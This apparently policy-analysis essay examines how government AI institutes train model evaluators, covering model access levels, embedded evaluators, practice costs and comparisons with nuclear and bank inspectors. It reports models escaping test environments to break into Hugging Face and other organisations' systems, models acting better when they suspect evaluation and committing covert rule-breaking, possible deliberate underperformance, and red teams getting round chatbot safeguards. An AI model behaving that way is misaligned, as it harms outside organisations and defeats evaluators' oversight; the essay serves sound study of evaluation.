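Britain got most of its expertise in testing models by hiring people who already had it. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The Star reports that the rest of the staff came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and that many of them gave up much higher pay for what some called a government "tour of duty".

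When experts on temporary appointments leave, the institute keeps their software and notes but loses whatever they never wrote down. Hiring them only postpones the training problem unless other staff learn from them while they are there.

Both institutes also bought expertise from contractors. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Britain's institute built one of its tests, a simulated computer network for practising attacks (a cyber range) called Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. CAISSI has worked with Scale, an AI company that also builds tests. They announced their agreement in February 2025 and published their first joint benchmark, a test of chemistry risks called DualChem, twenty months later, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale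 publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Britain took less than a third of that time to publish its first results. The changes in CAISSI's leadership may have caused some of the delay.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways a government can have evaluations developed. It can develop them itself, work with contractors, fund others through grants, or leave the work to AI companies. Working with contractors brings in specialists and still lets the team use classified information, but it takes money and coordination. Grants encourage more people to enter the field but give the government less control over quality. AI companies have the most expertise, but they also have a reason to produce favourable results.

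They also point out that people may need to know a lot about how a test was made to interpret the result. A government can buy a finished benchmark, but staff who had no part in making it may not know whether a surprising score comes from the model or from a badly written question. Joint development is probably worth the extra trouble because the government's own staff see which tasks the specialists rejected and why.

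The institutes have also learned from each other. Britain and the United States signed an agreement in 2024 and began testing models together. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help, and that several national institutes now use Inspect. Leung went to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre in 2026.

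Australia and other late starters should reach their first result sooner than Britain did, because Britain had to write the testing software first. If one of them reached it much faster with similar staff and funding, that would be fairly good evidence of how much time codifying the work in software saves. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet.

Hiring, contracting and joint tests bring existing skill into government. The argument about tacit knowledge concerns creating new skill by training capable people who have never evaluated a model. The institutes seem to have published almost nothing on how long that training takes.

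### From hidden flags to a defended network

The British institute has tested models' hacking skills from the start, so its early and recent work can be compared. In 2024 it relied heavily on capture-the-flag challenges. In results it published that May, models solved simple challenges meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with those meant for university students.

In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking ability. The Star reports that no other government organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The main test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and takes a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it.

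The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In 2024 it had expected even its quickest automated tests to take one to two weeks from start to report. But the institute may have had the model for some time before the announcement, so the six days don't measure how quickly it could test a model by then.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the next range, Zero Energy, as the institute's hardest so far. The range simulates a company whose office, management and research systems are in separate parts of a network with automatic protection against attacks. The model starts on one machine with no login details and has to obtain the scrambled password of the research systems' chief administrator.

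GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate is very likely above three in four. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

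The institute's biggest advance was to build Zero Energy, a test network with no deliberate way in. The designer of a capture-the-flag challenge knows where the flag is and at least one way to reach it, so a model that fails has missed a known solution. If every model had failed Zero Energy, its builders would have had to work out whether the models were not capable enough or the network had no exploitable flaw. When the models succeeded, the staff had to reconstruct attacks that nobody had planned, which required knowledge of cryptography and the operating system's internals. An inexperienced team could run Zero Energy from a set of files but would find it much harder to explain the results.

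Other parts of the institute's work have changed less. The password is still a kind of flag, so a computer can score the test. The institute says it has not found the models' limits, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. It said much the same about elicitation in 2024.

It is also unclear how much of the change reflects the staff's skill. A model that struggled with challenges for university students would have made no progress in the Zero Energy range, so the institute had little reason to build one like it in 2024, even if it could have. By 2026 it also had more money and outside specialists. The comparison shows that an institute can reach this level within three years, but it may be possible sooner.

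### A wrong forecast and a wrong router setting

The staff had also expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

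Forecasts like this one could give evaluators a track record, as nuclear tests once did for weapons designers. Some of the world's most experienced government evaluators got this one badly wrong. One forecast is not much of a record, and the pace of progress in 2026 surprised many people, but the error suggests that experience with last year's models is a poor guide to what this year's can do. It also suggests that ministers should see many such forecasts before they rely on anyone's sense of how hard a task is.

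The forecast was also for a harder network than the one the models faced. The institute later found that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Nobody knows whether the models would have solved the range if it had been set up correctly. The institute plans to fix the fault and test models from both outside and inside the network.

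The Jakarta Post quotes the institute as saying that its results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". An official who briefs a minister has to explain that this is reasonable as a claim about what the models can do with more help, but would be misleading as a claim about what they could do to a real company. The test had no human defenders, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and the router gave the models a head start.

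More practice on frontier models would probably not have prevented the router error. It was an ordinary network engineering mistake, made despite help from a security company and a review by the national cyber agency. A trial run with human attackers might have caught it. The institute deserves credit for finding and publishing the fault, since readers would not have guessed it from the headline result.

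The British institute has also had less control over how much practice its staff get with new models than one might expect from its budget. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, access returned after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was testing new models again in October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An interruption of a year would affect evaluators' training, though 17 days hardly would.

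### Tests that reached real organisations

The router error did no harm outside the test. The institute ran Zero Energy with internet access switched off, so the models could only attack machines it had built as targets.

Several company tests went worse in 2026. The Straits Times reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and reached one of its working databases. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude broke into other organisations' systems in separate incidents. The test environments evidently did not keep the models away from real systems.

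A competent evaluator must therefore be able to run a test safely as well as interpret the result. Someone who is very good at noticing when a low score is wrong may still not notice that a practice network is connected to the outside world. Such oversights are becoming more dangerous because stronger models can do more damage in a badly sealed environment and may find the gap before their testers do.

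The incidents complicate the argument that evaluators mainly need years of practice with frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic staff have better access to their own models than any government does, and some have tested them for years, but the breaches still happened. Routine may even have made people less careful, although the public accounts don't establish that.

Much of what would have helped is explicit knowledge. Switching off the internet is a rule that a recruit can follow on his first day. The British institute's other precautions are also easy to write down: it hires people to try to break into its systems, gives staff only the access their role requires, and uses code names for companies and for each test of an unreleased model. Rules don't cover everything. Some evaluations need the web, so somebody has to decide which sites the model may reach and who watches it. But a new institute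 could teach the rules and rehearse them on a weak open-weight model before asking a company for a strong one.

### Ready-made experts

The British institute took six months to produce its first result. If it hired people who could already evaluate models, those six months reflect how long it took to recruit staff and don't show how long it would take to train a new evaluator.

The objection is right about the six months, and a government without the same recruits should not plan on the same timeline. Britain could offer work near the prime minister's office, a large budget and a location in London, where Google DeepMind is based. A country with lower pay and no AI company nearby would have to train more of its people itself.

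But most of the institute's recruits must have arrived with a related skill, such as machine learning, computer security or biology, and learned to evaluate frontier models on the job. Hardly any experienced evaluators existed in 2023. ChatGPT had come out only a year earlier, and few people outside the AI companies had tested such systems for dangerous abilities. By December 2026 the longest-serving recruits had been at the institute for about three years.

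This suggests that an AI evaluator who already knows machine learning needs roughly three years at most to become competent, compared with five to ten for the weapons designers, if the institute's present staff count as competent. Their wrong forecast about Zero Energy is a reason to doubt that they do, but the weapons designers also made mistakes, and the British institute's reports are careful enough that I would accept them as the work of a competent team. The limit applies to the team rather than to each member, since some may depend heavily on a few more experienced colleagues who came from AI companies.

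Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which tries to get round models' safeguards. When the New York Times visited in May 2026, the institute was two and a half years old and Davies was 25, too young to have spent ten years learning the job. He had attended Harvard and then chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

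Davies may be unusually talented, and he may have done relevant research as a student. People can also learn his speciality, red-teaming, relatively fast, because a red-teamer asks a model for something forbidden, sees at once whether it refuses, and can try again thousands of times in a day. His team has automated part of the work with a program that sends a model many prompts. Somebody who judges whether a model *could* have succeeded with a better scaffold gets much less feedback, so we may not be able to infer from Davies's case how quickly that person learns.

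The institutes could answer most of this from their own personnel files. They presumably know each technical recruit's background and start date, and when the recruit first ran an evaluation without close supervision. An anonymized table of this information would show whether people from AI companies became independent sooner than people from universities, and by how many months. The table would describe only a select group of people, but a government that hires from the same pool needs to know about that group.

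## What model access and computing power practice requires

The British institute's staff learned much of their work on models that companies voluntarily gave them access to, and such access can be very limited. Someone who can only send a model questions never learns to retrain it or examine what happens inside it. The access a government negotiates therefore determines which parts of the job its trainees can learn.

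### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level covers what evaluators may do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The levels are meant for testing rather than training, but what each one provides also determines which skills someone could practise.

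| Level | What the company provides | Skills a trainee can practise |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries, versions saved during training, a version without safety training, the model's raw reasoning, a switch for the safety filters | Prompting, building scaffolds, reading transcripts and hidden reasoning |
| AL2 (grey-box) | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Fine-tuning to bring out an ability, measuring more precisely, probing safeguards |
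| AL3 (white-box) | All of AL2, plus the model's internal activity, fine-tuning towards a custom goal, full access to the filters, and the company's own test reports | Examining internal activity, checking the company's results |

AL1 includes more than the term "black-box" suggests, because evaluators also get a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse requests. In the Cybench run where the model declined steps as too dangerous, evaluators could have used such a version to measure how much of the low score came from refusals. AL1 is also enough for most of the large elicitation gains that researchers have measured, such as those from bigger token budgets and better harnesses.

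Some measurements take far fewer queries at AL2 because the evaluator can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 10 percent of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points, while one who can see the probabilities may need to ask only once. Log-probabilities help less when a task takes hundreds of steps. Fine-tuning is probably the more important skill to practise at AL2, because the evaluator has to choose the training examples and then judge whether the training taught the model something new or brought out an ability it already had.

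At AL3 the evaluator can see activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. According to Charnock and colleagues, methods that use this access have proved most useful on open models, and no outside evaluator had piloted them on a closed model by January 2026.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, so all three levels include that much time. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than even the lowest level includes. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. They relied on public information, so some private arrangements may already be better.

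### Apollo's case for looking inside

The best-known argument for access beyond AL1 is Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026). Models increasingly show "evaluation awareness", meaning they distinguish a test from real use and may behave better in the test. An evaluator who sees only the output can't tell whether a model would behave as well in real use.

Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to test whether speculating about being evaluated affected the model's behavior. When they removed passages containing such speculation, its rate of covert actions (such as secretly breaking a rule) rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An evaluator can't edit the reasoning through ordinary queries, so an outsider with standard access could not have run the experiment.

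Reading a model's reasoning doesn't catch everything either. Anthropic's staff looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness the model stated. A trainee who had learned only to read reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo therefore asks companies to give outside evaluators access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. Where a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. It also proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators would get whatever the company's own testers used unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. Parity would be a good rule for training too, because government staff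 would learn to do the same job as the company's testers.

Apollo would benefit from more access, but its strongest figures come from experiments that the companies ran or helped with. Anthropic also had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often its model suspected a test. The figures are still hard to interpret because nobody can directly check whether a pattern of activity amounts to a suspicion. Practice might make people better at reading such signals, or it might only make them more confident in their readings.

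The argument for white-box access also concerns deception and loss of control. A government that wants to know whether a model can break into a network has less need for this access, unless it suspects that the model is deliberately underperforming. The government could train a few specialists to examine internal activity and let most of the team work at AL1 or AL2.

### Secrets on both sides

Companies have specific reasons to refuse access. Evaluators can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, and activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. An evaluator's notes on how to get round the safeguards would be valuable to an attacker. Supervising visitors also takes up engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another.

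That last worry is hard to reconcile with some companies' claim that outsiders need only a finished product and a manual, since it assumes that people learn something valuable by working inside a company. But it is weak evidence about evaluators' skills, because much of what companies want to protect is explicit knowledge, such as a model's design or the contents of its training data.

Evaluators also have information to protect. If a company sees their test questions, the questions may end up in training data, and if it knows their method, it can tune a model to it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) compares this with Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that recognised an official emissions test. The paper defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which the evaluator and the model's owner each need something that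 the other wants to keep private.

None of the available tools fully solves it:

- With a controlled interface, the model never leaves the company's servers, but the company can watch the tests. In one version it has to approve the evaluator's code first.
- Zero-knowledge proofs are a form of cryptography that can confirm a result without revealing the model. In the versions proposed so far, the company still sees the whole audit.
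- A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip whose contents neither side can read freely. In the one demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues discuss, the enclave could run only benchmarks, and the evaluators had to learn the model's architecture.
- A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs, but both sides would have to trust it and the company would have to give up some control.

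These tools protect a test better than they support learning. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who said, after an early audit by METR's predecessor, that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known how the audit worked. Secrecy preserved the auditors' independence but deprived them of expert advice. Trainees can avoid this trade-off by practising on test questions the institute no longer needs and discussing everything with the company's engineers, while the institute keeps its current questions private for the real evaluation.

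### A week with a model, or a year

Companies mostly give outside evaluators access to models for a particular release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside teams early versions of its models before release, starting with GPT-4. This access lets a government assess a model, but it is a poor way to train people. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new methods, build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. These are the tasks a newcomer most needs to try, but an experienced colleague with a deadline will probably do them instead.

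If a government had one week with each of twelve models a year, its staff would get 60 working days with unreleased models. At 20 days per model they would get 240, which is more than most people work in a year. Longer tests could come close to providing continuous access if the releases were spread across the year. But trainees would spend all of those days on tests whose results mattered, with little room for mistakes.

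To help evaluators practice, a company could keep an older model available after replacing it. Charnock and colleagues want this so that other evaluators can repeat published tests. It would also let a supervisor give the same exercise to this year's and next year's recruits and compare the results. The company would use some server capacity but reveal few new secrets.

Some outside evaluators already get access that doesn't depend on a model's release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed the risks of the agents that the companies were using internally. The assessment window was one month.

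METR then spent longer inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. That comes to roughly 28 person-weeks. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the work covered several unreleased Anthropic models.

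The staff who did this work presumably learned a great deal, but they can't pass much of it on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says that publishing the details would help others go faster. In Collins's terms, the withheld knowledge is relational tacit knowledge of the secret kind, and a government can acquire it only by having its own people present when the work is done.

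### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By the start of December both companies had signed agreements, on very different terms.

| Company | Evaluator | What the evaluator gets | Position by early December |
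|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with employee-like access | Under way since October |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Under way |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, with limits on what they can see | Announced in November |
| OpenAI | METR | Saved versions and records from the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | Announced in November |
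| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models and their raw reasoning | Due to start |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | Announced in November |

Anthropic had therefore kept its promise for one organisation, METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which relays a Reuters report, six people from METR have offices, company hardware and access to about the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged papers or the models' architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

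OpenAI had done less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment for early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes "scoped rules of access", though Apollo is allowed to explain publicly how the limits affected its work.

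OpenAI announced all four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked them to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which it signed in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the agreements may satisfy the accord but not Altman's pledge. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

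None of these evaluators works for a government. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for a public authority. A government could ask for the same arrangement for its own staff.

A government that wants to train people should not simply copy METR's terms, however. Clubic reports that the six work in isolation, and that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see what they are doing. This makes sense for secrecy, but if government staff worked on the same terms, six people would become skilled and the rest of the institute would learn almost nothing. The government should ask to rotate its staff regularly and to teach the methods even where the results stay secret.

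### What a year's practice costs

Nobody seems to have published a computing budget for training an evaluator, but the known costs of runs on the British institute's hacking tasks, in its Zero Energy range and on ARC-AGI-3 are enough for a rough estimate.

A trainee who spends 20 minutes on each transcript can look at 100 in about 33 hours, so 100 attempts a week is a sensible upper limit for ordinary practice. The estimate below assumes 44 working weeks, a set of runs in a difficult cyber range every month, and one full benchmark run with two harnesses, so that the trainee sees firsthand how much the harness affects the results. It also includes a rented machine for open-weight models, at an assumed price of $3 an hour for each chip.

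| Practice in one year | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tasks | 100 × 44 × $10 | $44,000 |
| Difficult cyber range | 12 runs × 12 months × $168 | $24,000 |
| One full benchmark, two harnesses | $26,000 + $17,000 | $43,000 |
| Machine with eight chips, 1,000 hours | 8 × 1,000 × $3 | $24,000 |
| Total | | $135,000 |

Practice for one trainee would cost $135,000 a year, less than the highest salary the British institute pays below its senior leadership. Ten trainees would cost $1.35 million a year, which is under 2 percent of the British institute's budget but nearly 14 percent of the American centre's. These figures exclude secure networks, failed set-ups and people to provide baselines.

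The total depends heavily on how long each attempt runs. The $10 figure includes one fivefold increase in the British institute's token limit. If the next generation of models needs another fivefold increase and prices stay the same, the ordinary tasks alone will cost $220,000. A trainee who ran ten attempts a week would spend only $4,400 on the ordinary tasks, and might learn nearly as much by reading every transcript closely. Several trainees could also share the big benchmark, because they would learn mostly by comparing the two sets of transcripts.

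AI companies sometimes pay for evaluators' computing. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for its eleven weeks there, and OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs. A government can accept such help during a formal test without much harm. Relying on it for a training programme would be unwise, because the company could then decide how much practice its future examiners get. Paying for the computing is also cheap compared with an institute's other costs.

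### Practising without anyone's permission

The main objection to negotiating for model access is that trainees can download an open-weight model and start practicing right away. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. If an evaluator needs three years to become competent, a four-month lag is short by comparison.

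Trainees who download a model also get more access than most companies offer. They can fine-tune it, remove its refusals, and record and change its activations, which covers nearly everything AL3 allows. They can practise for as long as they like, and the model will not change or disappear halfway through an exercise. During September's interruption in access, British testers could still work on models they had already downloaded. Running the model on the institute's own machines also largely removes the privacy problem, because no company can see the tests.

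People normally learn white-box skills on open models. Outsiders developed and tested most of these methods on open models, and until the November agreements hardly anyone outside the companies could have used them on anything else. An institute therefore has little reason to wait for a company to open its systems before training people to examine a model's internal activity.

Practice on open-weight models also covers much of the ordinary work. A trainee can build a scaffold, compare token budgets, look for faults a colleague has planted, or try to unlock a password-locked model. Exercises with a known answer are easier to set up on a model the institute fully controls.

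An open model does not come with the safety systems that a company puts around its own product. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. A trainee who has only removed refusals from a downloaded model has not practised getting past separate filters that screen each prompt and answer. The trainee could build imitation filters, but would be guessing at what the companies use.

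The trainee also lacks most of the information that the company's staff have. Open-weight developers often keep their training data private, and without it an evaluator may misread an impressive result. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a diagram language, which is less remarkable to someone who knows that the training data may have contained many TikZ drawings of animals. The trainee also cannot ask the people who built the model why it behaved oddly, and that kind of knowledge fixed the score in the case of OpenAI's reasoning setting.

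The four-month gap between open models and the newest ones matters more when a government has to judge a model than when a trainee is learning. Ministers will ask about the newest model, which is where new behaviour first appears. An evaluator who practises only on open models will regularly see new kinds of cheating or evaluation awareness for the first time during a real test. Four months is also an average across many benchmarks, and open models may be further behind in the skills a government worries about.

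Trainees could reasonably learn scaffolding, fine-tuning and white-box methods on open models from the first week, then get steady AL1 access to the newest closed models once they can use it well. A few specialists would need AL3. Companies would have to provide much less than if a whole team needed employee-like access.

Training evaluators only on open-weight models would fail if their skills did not carry over to closed ones, and there seems to be no published test of whether they do. An institute could test this by training some recruits only on open-weight models and others on both open and closed ones. After six months, it would give both groups the same unreleased model and compare the performance they got from it and the faults they found.

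## How long inspectors and examiners train in other fields

Unlike the AI institutes, older agencies publish how long they train people to judge complex systems that others built and run. Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners, much like AI evaluators, look for faults in something its owners know better than they do. Most of these agencies allow two to four years before a new person works without close supervision. These figures include a good deal of time spent waiting, but they come from official rules and audits, so they are better documented than the weapons designers' five to ten years.

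### Two years to inspect a reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its reactor inspectors 24 months to qualify. Under the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), recruits who finish a basic level of training may carry out parts of an inspection under detailed supervision. They then train in general inspection and in a speciality such as security or radiation protection. At the end, a board of at least three people questions each recruit for about two hours. The board is supposed to ask what the recruit would do in situations from the field, and to spend little time testing recall of technical facts. Those who pass can do the full range of inspections with routine oversight.

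Resident inspectors, who are stationed at a power plant, can qualify by a newer route with few compulsory courses. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) consists mostly of tasks that trainees practise with an experienced inspector as their mentor. When trainees think they can do a task alone, they ask the mentor to watch, and the mentor marks them as "met standards" or "not ready yet". For the final assessment, they get scenarios 30 to 45 days in advance and present their solutions to a panel.

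According to the NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025), the fundamental phase takes a few weeks and the basic phase several months. In the apprentice phase, which has no stated length, trainees do the daily inspections at a plant alone while a senior inspector teaches them the harder parts. Trainees can therefore do useful routine work alone, probably within a year, well before they are fully qualified. An AI institute could similarly let recruits run and report standard tests while a senior colleague interprets surprising failures.

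This route depends on having enough mentors. The NRC wants them to be highly skilled inspectors with time away from their normal duties, but a new AI institute can least spare its most skilled people.

Some specialities take longer. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that inspectors who check how plants account for nuclear material can need more than two years to qualify, and that the agency had no way to qualify more of them quickly. The auditors also checked the records of 148 staff in jobs that require a qualification and found that 41 (28 percent) were still in training. They chose divisions they were concerned about, so the share may be lower elsewhere. Still, a headcount alone could overstate how many people are ready to work alone.

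Safeguards inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, start inspecting much sooner. Recruits go on their first inspections after months of training, according to an older IAEA page. But they are already experienced professionals, usually with degrees in physics, chemistry or engineering, according to another. For young graduates, the IAEA runs a separate ten-month traineeship, meant to make them qualified candidates for such jobs. The short training is therefore for people who learned much of what they need elsewhere, as most of the British AI institute's recruits did.

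### Three years or more to lead a bank examination

American bank examiners work towards a commission, a certificate that lets them lead a bank examination. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, new examiners train for three years, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). They have to meet set benchmarks during training and pass a technical examination, according to the office's 2025 report of the same title.

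Two years earlier, Reg Report (2024) quoted the inspector general as putting the time from hiring to commission at about four years, a year longer. Either the FDIC shortened the programme or the sources counted the time differently.

Long training also means that many people leave before they finish it. Reg Report gives a turnover rate of 15.4 percent for FDIC examiners with two years of training, against 4.3 percent for other staff with the same length of service. If examiners left at 15.4 percent a year throughout a three-year programme, only about 61 percent would finish, and the agency would have to hire 16 or 17 people to get ten commissioned examiners. The FDIC also lost a fifth of its staff in 2025. A replacement examiner hired in 2026 would be commissioned in about 2029.

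The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which examines how lenders treat their customers, has published the most detail. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The CFPB Can Enhance Certain Aspects of Its Examiner Commissioning Program* (2024), examiners seeking a commission must work for at least a year at the grade just below commissioned examiner and lead at least two examinations under a commissioned colleague's supervision. They then take a final course, a 150-question multiple-choice test, and a case study in which they present their conclusions as if to a bank's board. In 2022 the pass rate was 80 percent for the test and 64 percent for the case study, which suggests that knowing the rules is easier than using them to reach a defensible conclusion.

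| Job | Official training time | What the person may do afterwards | Supervised practice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor inspector | Up to 24 months | Full range of inspections, with routine oversight | Parts of inspections under detailed supervision | NRC |
| Resident inspector | A few weeks, then several months, then an apprenticeship of no stated length | Same | Nearly every task, with a mentor | NRC |
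| FDIC bank examiner | About 3 years | Work as a commissioned examiner | Share not given | FDIC Office of Inspector General |
| CFPB examiner | At least 1 year at a set grade, up to about 7 years in all | Lead an examination | At least two examinations as acting leader | Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General |
| Safeguards inspector | Months, for experienced professionals | Go on first inspections | Share not given | IAEA |

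None of these sources gives the percentage of training spent on supervised practice. The NRC (2001) comes closest, describing an old two-year programme for entry-level inspectors in one region. Recruits normally did two rotations of three to six months each in different jobs, which is between a quarter and half of the programme.

### Time that nobody spends learning

A CFPB examiner who fails the case study has to wait at least four months to try again, and at least twelve months before each attempt after that. An examiner who passes on the third attempt qualifies at least 16 months later than one who passes on the first, even if they learned what they were missing in a few weeks. The required year at a particular grade also has as much to do with promotion as with skill. The bureau gave examiners seven years from hiring or five years from reaching that grade, whichever was later, to qualify,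 but it stopped enforcing those deadlines in October 2022.

Examiners also have to wait for a suitable examination before they can practise leading one, just as AI evaluators can't practise on an unreleased model until a company provides it. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that CFPB examiners' assignments and the amount of help they got from mentors varied widely, depending partly on their region.

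Those who failed the case study also complained of vague feedback. The bureau was vague on purpose, because a full explanation would have given away a case it wanted to reuse. AI institutes will be tempted to do the same to protect their secret test questions, but vague feedback is a bad way to teach.

The nuclear industry has some evidence that training programmes can be longer than necessary. *Innovative Approach to the Nuclear Initial License Operator Training*, from the industry body NEI, describes how Duke Energy cut reactor operator training to 12 months, from between 15 and 24 months at its six plants. Operators run reactors rather than inspect them, and the claim that quality did not suffer comes from the industry. Even so, the plants were preparing people for similar licences, and differences in how fast people learn are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

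Official training times can also be too short. The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Watchdog* (2017) reported that, according to the inspector general, managers may have encouraged examiners to go through parts of the programme before they were ready because the CFPB needed more qualified staff. An AI institute would face similar pressure when ministers were waiting for answers.

Setting up a training programme also takes time. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the American housing finance companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, started one because it had too few commissioned examiners. After four years and $7.7 million in spending, it had fewer than when it started, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA's Housing Finance Examiner Commissioning Program* (2018).

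Excluding time spent waiting, I would guess that a person with a relevant degree needs one to three years to learn one of these jobs. The lower end comes from the resident inspectors, who do routine work alone after the basic phase, and the upper end from the FDIC. The NRC tells supervisors to give credit for earlier experience whenever possible, which supports the idea that background matters a lot.

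### When experience makes judgment better

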